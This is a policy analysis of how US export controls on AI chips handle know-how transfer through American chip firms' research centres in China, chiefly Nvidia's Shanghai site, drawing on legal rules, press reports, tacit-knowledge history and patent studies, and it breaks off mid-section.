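# Chip firms' research centres in rival countries and the limits of export controls on computing power

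## What do compute export controls restrict, and why might research centres matter?

Export controls require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical information to certain countries or users, or for certain uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The American companies that design these chips also employ engineers there. Nvidia, the largest of them, announced a new research and development centre in Shanghai in May 2025, soon after the US government restricted the H20, a chip whose performance Nvidia had reduced for Chinese buyers. Such a centre ships no chips, so anything it passed to Chinese competitors or the Chinese state would be know-how, meaning the knowledge engineers need to make a design or process work, whether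 or not it is written down.

### Why governments control computing power

An AI system needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy and people can change jobs, but computing power comes from manufactured chips. These AI chips carry out enormous numbers of calculations at once, and only a few companies can manufacture them, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). They also depend on high-bandwidth memory, a scarce type of fast memory stacked beside the processor. A government that controls the few suppliers can therefore slow a rival in a way that guarding algorithms cannot.

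The official reasons for the controls are partly military and partly commercial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces them, said it tightened them in October 2023 to limit China's ability to modernise its armed forces with critical technologies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, adds the aim of keeping the American lead in chips and AI while slowing China's development of competing capabilities.

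*The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, breaks the October 2022 policy into more specific goals. One was to cut off China's supply of high-end chips. The others were to stop China from designing and making such chips itself, and from building its own chipmaking machines. Know-how matters for these other goals because they concern what Chinese engineers can do rather than what Chinese companies can buy.

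### How an AI chip gets made

Senior engineers first decide on a chip's architecture, including how many calculating units it will have, which number formats they will handle, how much memory sits next to them and how fast data moves between them. Logic designers then describe the chip in a specialised programming language, specifying what each block does at every tick of the clock. At the same time, engineers verify the design by simulating the code against a very large number of test cases to find mistakes. They do this before manufacture because fixing a mistake afterwards can take months and require a new set of masks, the stencils from which a factory prints the chip.

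In physical layout, engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to translate the code into logic gates, place billions of transistors and route the wires between them. They rework the result until signals arrive on time and the chip stays within its power limit. The company then sends the finished layout file to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs.

No physical chip exists until the foundry makes the masks and builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. In packaging, technicians cut the wafers into separate dies, mount them with their memory and test them. Finally, the company releases the software that lets programmers use the hardware (drivers, compilers and libraries), again as files, and updates it for years afterwards.

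Customs officers can act on the products of chip manufacture and packaging, and on the machines and materials used to make them. Architecture, logic design, verification, layout and software work produces only files and skills. Border controls also work better for some physical goods than for others. CSIS thinks they can work for chipmaking machines, which are heavy, made in small numbers and hard to install and maintain. Chips, by contrast, are small and made by the million, and CSIS thinks design software can very likely cross a border undetected.

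Even so, design know-how is not necessarily what Chinese companies lack most. CSIS also describes how Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, reportedly used shell companies to trick the Taiwanese foundry TSMC into making 2 million chiplets, the component dies of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI processors. Huawei already had a design and needed a factory, which a leak from an American design office would have done little to provide. A Chinese start-up with access to a foundry but a slow or faulty design, however, could benefit greatly from hiring a few experienced engineers.

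### The legal vocabulary

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US export rules for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Items that BIS considers sensitive carry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code exporters use to find out which controls apply. The 3 in 3A090, the code for advanced AI chips, stands for electronics, and the A stands for physical equipment. The E in 3E001 stands for technology, which legally means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

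Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its "total processing performance", or TPP. TPP is roughly the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs just under 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", meaning it normally refuses them. Exporters also need a licence to send specified items to foreign organisations on the Entity List. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to some goods made in other countries with American technology, software or equipment.

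Exports include transfers of software and information as well as goods. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long counted sending software code out of the country, and even making software available for download abroad, as an export. Emailing a controlled design document from California to an engineer at a research centre in Shanghai is also an export, because the information goes to China. If a company instead releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rules exclude a good deal of technical information, such as published material, which limits what they can restrict at a centre in Shanghai.

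### The controls from October 2022 to December 2026

The first rules, in October 2022, created new ECCNs for advanced chips and chipmaking machines. One threshold was based on the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023, BIS responded with limits based on total processing performance and on performance density, which relates processing power to chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and put 140 more Chinese and China-linked organisations on the Entity List. Chip designers can legally design around a published threshold, as Nvidia did more than once.

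In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced closed AI models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Within a few months, it both tightened and loosened controls on China. It required licences for the H20 and for EDA software, dropped the EDA requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets, and in August approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government.

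BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to send H200-class chips from the United States to China. A chip qualifies if it was already on sale in the United States, its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples from the shipments, and the buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely. The easier treatment covers only "commodities", which under the EAR exclude software and technology. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence to buy an H200 while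 the information needed to develop one stayed under stricter review.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Kessler later pressed staff to speed up approvals, three people told The Information for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By November, Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Nvidia then chose to halt sales, even though the US had approved them. Colette Kress, its acting chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November, days after Jensen Huang had stepped down amid a scandal over smuggled chips, according to Technopolis News'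 *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang returned as chief executive before the end of the month.

BIS meanwhile tightened the rules again. Since an advisory opinion of 2009 it had held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in a Malaysian data centre that it could not lawfully import. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows this opening. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total, or roughly 760 H200s, to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists the other changes:

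- new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand;
- stricter checks on the orders that foundries and packaging firms accept from chip designers without approved status;
- formal repeal of most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The change for foundries affects chip design, but only when a design is about to be manufactured. None of the changes governs where an American chip firm may employ engineers.

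In September 2025 BIS expanded its controls on listed organisations to cover their affiliates. It then suspended the expansion, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. Which companies the controls cover matters for transfers of know-how as well as goods. The Congressional Research Service notes that when Huawei sold its Honor phone business in 2020, it reportedly transferred research teams and design capabilities too. BIS never put Honor on the Entity List.

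### Legal gaps and enforcement gaps

Know-how can get past export controls through a legal gap, where the rules permit or do not address a transfer, or through an enforcement gap, where the rules forbid the transfer but the authorities have little chance of detecting or proving it.

Suppose an engineer spends five years on verification at an American firm's centre in Shanghai, then joins a Chinese chip designer without taking any files. The new employer's testing soon improves because the engineer knows how to organise it and where bugs tend to occur. If this knowledge is general professional skill and not controlled information about a particular chip, BIS has nothing to license, and the transfer falls into the legal gap. Now suppose a new colleague asks how the American firm solved a problem in one of its advanced chips, and the engineer explains the controlled design from memory. That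 explanation needs a licence, but nobody applies for one, and the conversation leaves no record for investigators to find.

Both gaps have well-documented counterparts in the trade in computing power and software. Remote access to restricted chips was a legal gap for about seventeen years. Smuggling is an example of the enforcement gap. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang conceded to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China and said that the company had not known. Cadence, an American maker of EDA software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 over sales to a Chinese military university between 2015 and 2021. The plea came ten years after the first sale, and the case concerned a commercial product, which generates contracts and payments that a conversation between engineers does not.

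Only a new rule can close a legal gap, while an enforcement gap calls for inspections, records and penalties. Banning transfers that nobody can observe would only turn a legal gap into an enforcement gap. On the legal side, the Congressional Research Service in September 2025 described research and development and the training of Chinese staff as among the parts of the chip supply chain still open to China.

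### Why China

The strictest chip controls cover all countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. But nearly all the evidence about research centres concerns China, mainly because the centres are there. Intel and Nvidia also employed engineers in Russia until 2022, when both halted operations there after the invasion of Ukraine.

China also has an industry that can use what it learns. In 2014 its government set out to build a world-leading position in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030, and its policy of "military-civil fusion" seeks military uses for commercial technology. It also has leverage over foreign firms. The Congressional Research Service says China requires companies in strategic sectors, including chips, to work with a partner tied to the government, and it warns that Beijing may press for technology through Nvidia's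 new Shanghai centre. For this suspicion it cites a letter from two senators, not a documented leak.

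## What do American chip firms do in their Chinese research centres?

Nvidia has employed chip engineers in Shanghai since 2005, and they have worked on several generations of its processors. The company's presence in the city became a political issue in May 2025, when the Financial Times reported that it was planning a new research centre there.

### The reported plan for Shanghai

The newspaper cited two unnamed people, who said that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had discussed the centre with Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, in April. Nvidia itself did not break the news, though later accounts sometimes speak of an announcement. According to the summary in AFP's *Nvidia plans China research centre as export curbs bite* (2025), the centre's staff would study what Chinese customers wanted and "the complex technical requirements needed to satisfy Washington's curbs". Core design and production would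 stay outside China because of rules on transferring intellectual property.

According to TechNode, a Chinese technology news site that also summarised the report, the centre would contribute to Nvidia's worldwide research in verification, product optimisation and autonomous driving. Nvidia was renting offices with room for its current staff and more, and the city government had shown initial support. The company already employed about 2,000 people in Shanghai.

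The meeting with the mayor took place on 18 April. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Recap* (2025) records that Gong asked for deeper collaboration with local companies and that Huang called the city a key research and development base for Nvidia. It does not mention a new centre, so the only evidence for that plan is the newspaper's two sources.

### What Nvidia's statements exclude

Nvidia would neither confirm nor deny the project to AFP, but its spokesperson denied that designs for GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) were going to China "to be modified to comply with export controls". Five days later the company told China Daily in writing that it was "simply leasing a new space for existing employees", who needed room as they returned to the office after the pandemic. The scope of their work would not change (Shi, 2025, *Nvidia clarifies Shanghai expansion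 plans*).

The spokesperson's sentence deals with one particular fear. Nvidia had already weakened several chips for the Chinese market, and it was now denying that engineers in China would do the next round of this work. That leaves a good deal open:

- Nvidia could send GPU designs to Shanghai for another purpose, such as verification or layout.
- Engineers there could design other kinds of chip, or write software.
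- They could work out what a chip for the Chinese market would need, and leave the changes to designers in California.
- They could open files stored on an American server. Nvidia might not call this "sending", although the export rules can treat giving them access to controlled information as an export.

An unnamed source went much further, telling CNBC that Nvidia was sending no intellectual property or GPU designs "there" at all, according to NBC San Diego's *Nvidia says it is not sending GPU designs to China*. "There" could mean the newly rented offices or China as a whole. In a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published later that month, two senators wrote that Nvidia had said core GPU designs remain outside China, a broader claim than its spokesperson had made.

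Nvidia promised that the scope would not change but did not describe the existing scope, so it is hard to judge how reassuring the promise is. Its statements also contradict little of the Financial Times report, since a company can rent a larger office for its existing researchers and also ask them to study Chinese customers' needs. Nvidia and the newspaper disagree mainly about whether to call that a new centre.

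### What the Shanghai staff work on

The fullest description of the existing work is *英伟达中国的4000多名员工，何去何从？* ("Where will Nvidia's 4,000-plus employees in China go?") by 管, 申 and 董 (2026), reporters at the Chinese business outlet LatePost. They interviewed Nvidia employees in November 2026 and read their LinkedIn profiles. They put the Chinese workforce at about a tenth of Nvidia's 42,000 employees. The Shanghai office is the largest on the mainland and mainly does research and development. The Beijing office handles more of the sales, partnerships and system design for customers, while engineers in Shenzhen assemble and test servers alongside the suppliers that build them.

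This does not fit well with TechNode's summary, according to which the 2,000 people in Shanghai work mainly in sales and support. Huang's description of the city and Nvidia's job listings both favour the LatePost account. One listing that the senators cited was for an engineer in Shanghai to help develop application-specific chips. Some of the disagreement may be about words, since an engineer who tunes software for a Chinese customer is doing both support and development. Neither account gives the most important figure here, the number of people who work on AI chips.

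The chip engineering team began in 2005, when Nvidia sent a manager from its Silicon Valley headquarters to run it. From 2007 its engineers helped design and mass-produce several generations of GPUs and of Tegra, a line of chips for devices such as tablets and game consoles. One employee told 管 and colleagues that the team had never been able to see the RTL (register-transfer level) code of Nvidia's GPUs, the source code that logic designers write. The employee said that for data-centre GPUs the team mainly does physical design and verification, and tests finished chips. On Tegra and some CPUs (general-purpose processors), it joins earlier, while colleagues are still settling the architecture.

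This account is specific, but it comes from one anonymous person. If it is right, Nvidia's published denial was accurate, but the unnamed source's broader claim was wrong, at least for China as a whole, because nobody can lay out a GPU without some form of its design.

Nvidia's software teams in Shanghai work on core parts of its AI software. According to their profile, one manager there has led the teams behind TensorRT and TensorRT-LLM, which make trained AI models run faster on Nvidia chips. Other engineers develop CUTLASS, a library for the matrix arithmetic that AI models rely on, and Nvidia has been recruiting in Shanghai for NCCL, which moves data between GPUs working on the same problem. Nvidia offers these products worldwide, so American AI companies use code that engineers in Shanghai helped to write.

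Nvidia's autonomous driving team grew quickly after Wu Xinzhou, who had led similar work at the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, joined the company in August 2023 to run its worldwide car business. By that December, the team had nearly 300 people in China. They adapt Nvidia's software to particular cars and test it on the road.

### The site since May 2025

It is unclear whether Nvidia ever opened a separate new centre. 管 and colleagues describe the Shanghai office at length but mention no other site. In July 2026, the company began a large recruitment drive for robotics staff in Shanghai, Beijing and Shenzhen, according to TechNode's *NVIDIA expands robotics hiring in China* (2026). The jobs covered robot control, the simulated environments in which robots learn, deployment, and systems for industrial customers. None of this is AI chip design, but it goes beyond providing office space for existing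 employees.

Over the same period, Nvidia reduced its Chinese engineers' access to its software. A person close to its Chinese business told LatePost that in 2026 the company began closing off some low-level software interfaces that had been open to teams there.

Huang's resignation on 12 November then left the staff unsure of their future. Managers held two internal meetings the following week without mentioning the Chinese operation, though the employees LatePost interviewed knew of no layoffs or reorganisation. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026) reports that the board brought Huang back on 23 November, after hearing from senior US officials and concluding that his return posed no national security risk. A week later, Nvidia said it would set up a national security team to assess its products, services and customers, according to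 Yildirim's *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings* (2026). Such an assessment would not necessarily cover what the company's own engineers in Shanghai can access on their computers.

### AMD, Intel and Qualcomm

Among other American chip firms, Intel opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 and AMD opened a research and development centre in Shanghai in 2006. The present size of their operations is harder to establish, because American securities rules do not require listed companies to break down their workforce by country or task, and job listings do not show how many people already do the work advertised. Even for Nvidia, the figures come from the company's own remarks and from journalists. Huang gave the total of more than 4,000 during a visit to Beijing in April 2025, according to Dao Insights.

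| Firm and site | Start | Staff | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, all of China | About 2000 | More than 4,000 | See the sites below |
| Nvidia, Shanghai | 2005 (chip engineering team) | About 2,000 in 2025 | Verification, physical design, chip testing, software, autonomous driving, robotics |
| Nvidia, Beijing | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Sales, partnerships, system design for customers, robotics |
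| Nvidia, Shenzhen | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Server assembly and testing with suppliers, robotics |
| Intel | 1998 (Beijing laboratory) | Not confirmed | Current tasks not confirmed |
| AMD | 2006 (Shanghai centre) | Not confirmed | Current tasks not confirmed |
| Qualcomm | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Current tasks not confirmed |

Nvidia's practices in China are not reliable evidence of AMD's or Intel's, because each company chooses how to divide its work. Even if Nvidia keeps its GPU source code away from Shanghai, AMD or Intel may not do the same.

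### What an engineer must see to do the work

To verify a design, an engineer needs its specification, which sets out what each block should do, and a working model to test. Simulation software can run encrypted code, so a company can let engineers test a design without showing them the code. Finding out why a test failed is then much harder, because the engineer has to trace the fault back through the code. One Chinese employee of Nvidia described receiving 100 test cases from headquarters, running them all and sending back the results, unable to investigate failures without the source code. The employee described the role as a mere "test executor" and worried that AI coding agents would soon take it over.

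Restricting an engineer's access protects the design but also makes the engineer less useful. Even with restricted access, someone who runs Nvidia's tests for years learns what the company checks, how thoroughly it checks, and which kinds of block tend to fail.

**Physical design.** Layout engineers don't need the RTL code because they work from a netlist, a file that software generates from the code. It lists every logic gate in a block and every connection between the gates. The engineers also need the block's speed and power targets, a plan of where it sits on the chip, and the foundry's confidential data on the transistors and wires it can make.

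A netlist is very hard to read because it lacks most of the names and comments that explain a design to a human, but it describes the logic completely. So even if engineers in Shanghai never saw the GPU source code, as claimed, they could have handled the same circuits in another form. A company can limit this exposure by giving each team only a few blocks of the design. Nvidia has not publicly disclosed how it divides its GPUs among teams.

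Some engineers test finished chips, for which they need early samples from the factory, test programs and documentation of the chip's internal controls. They measure how fast the chip runs, how much power it draws and where it fails. After the United States tightened its export rules in 2022, Nvidia found it difficult to send samples of some advanced GPUs to China, and it moved part of the testing to a laboratory in India. Its Chinese engineers now travel there or connect to the equipment remotely. The rules have kept these samples out of China, but engineers in Shanghai can still run the tests and read the results.

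**Driver and library software.** A driver passes instructions from the operating system to the chip, and the people who write it need to know the chip's internal controls in detail. Library writers need to know how the chip moves data between its memories, how long each operation takes, and which combinations run slowly. Much of this is in public manuals, and anyone, including Nvidia's Chinese competitors, can read the source code of its CUTLASS and NCCL libraries. The sensitive information is about chips that are not yet on sale. Nvidia's programmers need it months before a chip's launch if a library is to be ready on the day. LatePost does not establish how much of this information reaches Shanghai, and the tightening of low-level interfaces in 2026 suggests that the amount has been changing.

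**Customer support.** Support engineers can do most of their work with product documentation, but they also learn which workarounds solve which problems, a lot about the customer's business, and sometimes what Nvidia plans to sell next. Nvidia has advertised for a product manager in China to deal with the teams behind open AI models such as Qwen and Kimi. The job includes trying to obtain new models before their release so that engineers can prepare Nvidia's software for them. Other staff run computing clusters for customers, and some fear that the American rules of November 2026 on remote computing will reduce their work.

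Information also travels from Chinese customers to Nvidia. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, it had to set aside 20 of the 132 computing units on each chip, about 15%, to handle communication between chips. It publicly asked hardware makers to give this job to a dedicated processor. Nvidia later improved its communication software so that the task used fewer units.

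## How does know-how leave a research centre, and how much of it does?

Know-how can leave an American chip firm's Chinese research centre when engineers change employer, someone copies files, officials demand information, or staff share it in their ordinary work with local suppliers and universities. No public study measures how much leaves by any of these routes. The nearest statistical evidence comes from patents filed before 2002, and it is better evidence of how companies protected themselves than of how much they lost.

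### The routes out

| Route | What moves | Who acts | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff changing employer | Skills, memories of design choices and of failed attempts | The engineer and the new employer | A resignation and a new job, but no record of what the engineer explains there |
| Copying of files | Specifications, code, netlists, test results | An employee or an outside hacker | Access logs and downloads, if the company keeps and checks them |
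| Pressure from the state | Whatever officials ask for | Officials, and the managers or staff who comply | Perhaps a written request, which the company may have to keep secret |
| Suppliers and universities | Product requirements, test methods, research ideas | Both sides, usually under contract | Contracts, joint papers, joint patents |

An engineer who changes jobs remembers which tests found the most bugs, how many people a block of the chip needed, and which ideas the company tried and dropped. A competitor can save months by not repeating a failed idea, and its finished chip would not show that it had done so. Much of this knowledge is general professional skill, so it falls into the legal gap.

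Copied files are better evidence, but copying can be hard to detect, because an employee with legitimate access does not have to break into anything and photographing a screen leaves no download to find. How useful the files are depends on the stage of design they come from. The RTL code that logic designers write is not tied to any factory, so another team can rerun it through design software for a different foundry. A netlist is built from one foundry's library of logic cells, so converting it takes more work. A finished layout fits a single manufacturing process. TSMC makes Nvidia's leading GPUs, and a Chinese foundry could not simply make chips from the same layout file. If Nvidia's Shanghai engineers see netlists and layouts but never the RTL code, as one of them told LatePost, they handle the versions that are harder to reuse. They could still learn a lot from them, such as how much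 of the chip Nvidia gives to each function.

The company usually decides for itself what to share with suppliers and universities. A firm that assembles servers has to know how much power a chip draws, how hot it gets and how it connects to neighbouring chips, and the same firm may assemble servers for a Chinese chip company. Universities supply interns, recruits and research partners. The company can use contracts to limit what it discloses, but it can't easily stop a supplier's engineers from learning from the work.

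### What Chinese officials can demand

People who worry about state pressure usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request this help. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 also requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes, though the agencies must first go through strict approval procedures. A subsidiary that an American company registers in Shanghai is a Chinese legal entity, so these duties apply to it, and Article 7 also applies to its Chinese engineers personally.

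However, Article 22 of the Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, forbids officials to use administrative measures to force foreign investors to transfer technology. A company can cite it if an official makes a permit conditional on handing over a design. It is much less clear that the law would help against a request from an intelligence agency, or a hint that a more cooperative company would get its permits sooner.

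No publicly documented case shows Chinese authorities using Article 7 to get chip designs out of an American firm, but a company that received such a request might have to keep quiet about it. Chinese authorities have acted against foreign firms on other grounds. In 2023 they detained five Chinese employees of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain. Both firms' business was gathering information about China, so the cases are limited evidence about demands for technology. They do show that local staff are the most exposed to pressure.

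Chinese officials' legal power over chip firms is documented, but they are only suspected of using it to obtain designs. They can get only the files that the firms' staff in China can open and what those staff remember, so the engineers' access matters more than the exact wording of the law.

### What files leave out

Copied files are enough to reproduce a technology only if somebody has written down everything that matters. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called the unwritten part tacit knowledge, and argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people, for instance, can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but cannot explain how.

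The best historical test of this idea comes from nuclear weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that bomb design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability to do it. Their longer account, in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff and on other countries' attempts to copy the American bomb.

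The Soviet Union tried to copy the first American atomic bomb using only documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. The Soviet team had excellent physicists and Stalin's full backing, but it still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, first asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. He later recalled that Soviet scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Much of the difficulty was practical, such as casting large, perfectly even blocks of explosive.

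Missing tacit knowledge explains only part of the four years. The Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had wrecked. The documents did help, because they gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer designs in parallel. But MacKenzie describes a similar pattern in Pakistan, which reportedly received a proven bomb design from China and then took several years to master the implosion system.

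*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) extends the argument to modern weapons. It compares imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's battleships before the First World War, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 fighter despite extensive cyber espionage. It attributes the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each new component can interfere with others. The copier therefore needs laboratories, factories, trained staff and accumulated experience to make use of what it obtains, which economists call absorptive capacity. Soviet spies once obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but the Soviet Union could not use it because its milling machines were not accurate enough.

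Mauro Gilli listed the usual defects of stolen designs in an interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019). The designs may leave out technical details, be out of date, contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider, or fail to show how the parts fit together.

Parts of this carry over to chips. An AI processor is at least as complex as a fighter aircraft, and a rival who obtained the code without the people might spend a long time finding out why its designers had made an odd-looking choice. But chip designers write down far more of their work than bomb designers do, because design software requires it. Chip engineers can also check logic in simulation with much greater confidence, though they still get surprises about speed, heat and power when the real chip arrives. American bomb designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they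 insisted that they still needed human judgement, as Mackenzie and Spinardi report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

Know-how is probably hard to steal by copying files in chip manufacture, easier in architecture and physical design, and easiest in RTL code and software, which a competent team can read, run and change.

### What people take with them

If tacit knowledge is hard to put in a file, it ought to travel with the people who have it. Gilli and Gilli argue that to replicate a weapon, an imitator needs access to the people who worked on it, ideally face to face. On this view, a research centre in Shanghai is a bigger worry than a hacked server in California, because it trains such people within commuting distance of Chinese competitors.

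Britain's bomb project tests this inference. More than twenty members of the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, several of them in central roles, and after the war they wrote a manual from memory so that Britain could duplicate the American bomb. By MacKenzie's account, they could list the components and explain the principle clearly, but none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, because none had done that job. The British eventually changed the design and took five years, longer than the Soviet Union had taken with documents alone.

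Britain gave its project fewer resources and lower priority than Stalin gave his, so the comparison does not show that experienced people are worth less than documents. It suggests instead that people take with them what they have personally done. Twenty people spread across a laboratory whose technical staff had grown to about 3,000 had large gaps in what they knew. Andrea Gilli made a similar point to Gady about modern weapons, saying that kidnapping one key engineer no longer works because the know-how is spread over "a myriad of individuals". Some of it lies in the routines teams use to check each other's work, rather than in any individual.

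This suggests that for a chip centre, who leaves, and whether they leave together, matters more than how many leave. A group that has taken a block through specification, verification and layout could probably reproduce much of that work if it stayed together. Knowledge of a particular chip loses value as the next generation arrives, but a sense of where bugs are likely to be may stay useful for a whole career.

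The receiving company matters as much as the engineers. Gilli and Gilli think civilian industry is little help in copying advanced weapons, because the skills needed are too specialised. But a Chinese AI chip designer that hires from Nvidia already does the same kind of work with similar methods, and its staff can understand what the new recruit knows. The main obstacle to imitation in their theory is therefore much lower for chip design than for stealth aircraft. Their evidence also stops in 2018, and a country can build up its ability to absorb foreign know-how with time and money.

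### Splitting work across sites

*Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection* (Zhao, 2006) draws on interviews with researchers and managers at foreign laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. The management scholar Minyuan Zhao conducted them in the summer of 2002 to learn why companies did advanced research in a country where they could not rely on the courts to protect it. Seven of the laboratories belonged to very large multinationals, including Intel.

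The staff were not very worried about theft. Some thought imitators could not copy their work because it built on years of experience inside the company. Others saw no reason for anyone to steal it. Intel's laboratory, for example, wrote compilers, device drivers and the BIOS, the software that starts up a computer, for Intel's own chips, and that BIOS is useless without them. Most laboratories produced algorithms and reports that colleagues elsewhere would build into a product. When a project came close to commercial use, the company might watch it more closely or move it out of China.

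Zhao (2004), in *Doing R&D in Countries with Weak IPR Protection*, turned this into a small model. A company has two technologies, which have values V₁ and V₂ on their own and are worth an extra amount I when it combines them. Imitators copy each one with a probability, p₁ or p₂, that depends on the country where the company develops it. If they copy only one, the company loses that technology's separate value. It loses the extra value I only if they copy both. The expected loss is then:

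p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + p₁p₂I

Suppose, for illustration, that each technology is worth 10 alone and the two together are worth 100, so that I is 80. The chance of imitation is 10% in the United States and 50% in China. The company expects to lose 30 if both projects are in China, 10 if it moves one to the United States, and 2.8 if it moves both. Splitting the projects avoids most of the expected loss while still letting the company hire cheaper engineers for one of them.

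The result depends on the two thefts being independent, so dividing the work protects a company only to the extent that it also divides access. Zhao's interviewees described laboratories closely connected to headquarters by company networks, and the thefts are not independent if an engineer in Shanghai can use such a network to open the American half of the project.

A more serious problem for export controls is that the model measures what the company loses, not what a rival gains. In 2002 few Chinese companies could do much with half of an Intel technology. Today a company such as Huawei may already have a version of the other half. The know-how it takes from an American centre might have little commercial importance to the American firm but still supply a missing part of the rival's design.

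The interviewees also had reasons to sound confident, since a manager who thought the laboratory was leaking would be arguing for its closure. Belderbos, Park and Carree (2021) start from the more pessimistic premise that multinationals have struggled to protect their knowledge in emerging economies. A presence in the local market may help. *Fearlessly Swimming Upstream to Risky Waters* (2019) finds that commercial operations in a region can compensate for weak intellectual property law by helping a company profit from its own inventions. However, this protects profits rather than secrets, and a firm that has stopped selling its main products in China, as Nvidia did with its licensed AI chips in November 2026, presumably benefits less.

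### What the patent studies found

To see whether the pattern in the interviews was general, Zhao collected the US patents that 1,567 American companies applied for between 1993 and 2001. Of these companies, 227 had developed at least one patent in one of 34 countries with weak intellectual property protection, including China and India. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so Zhao could count how many of the later citations to each patent came from the company that owned it. A high share of self-citations suggests that the company itself made most use of the invention.

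Within a given company, patents developed abroad were 20–30% less likely than American ones to be cited by the company's own later patents. Some gap is to be expected, because distance makes it harder for colleagues to use each other's work. But in countries with weak protection the gap almost disappeared, so inventions made there were about as closely tied to the rest of the company's work as American ones. Companies that did research in such countries also cited their own patents more overall, even after Zhao allowed for company size.

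In *Local R&D Strategies and Multilocation Firms*, Alcácer and Zhao (2012) studied 16 leading chip companies, including Intel, AMD, Samsung and TSMC. They grouped chip inventions from 1998 to 2001 by where the inventors lived, then examined what the leading companies did differently when competitors were nearby.

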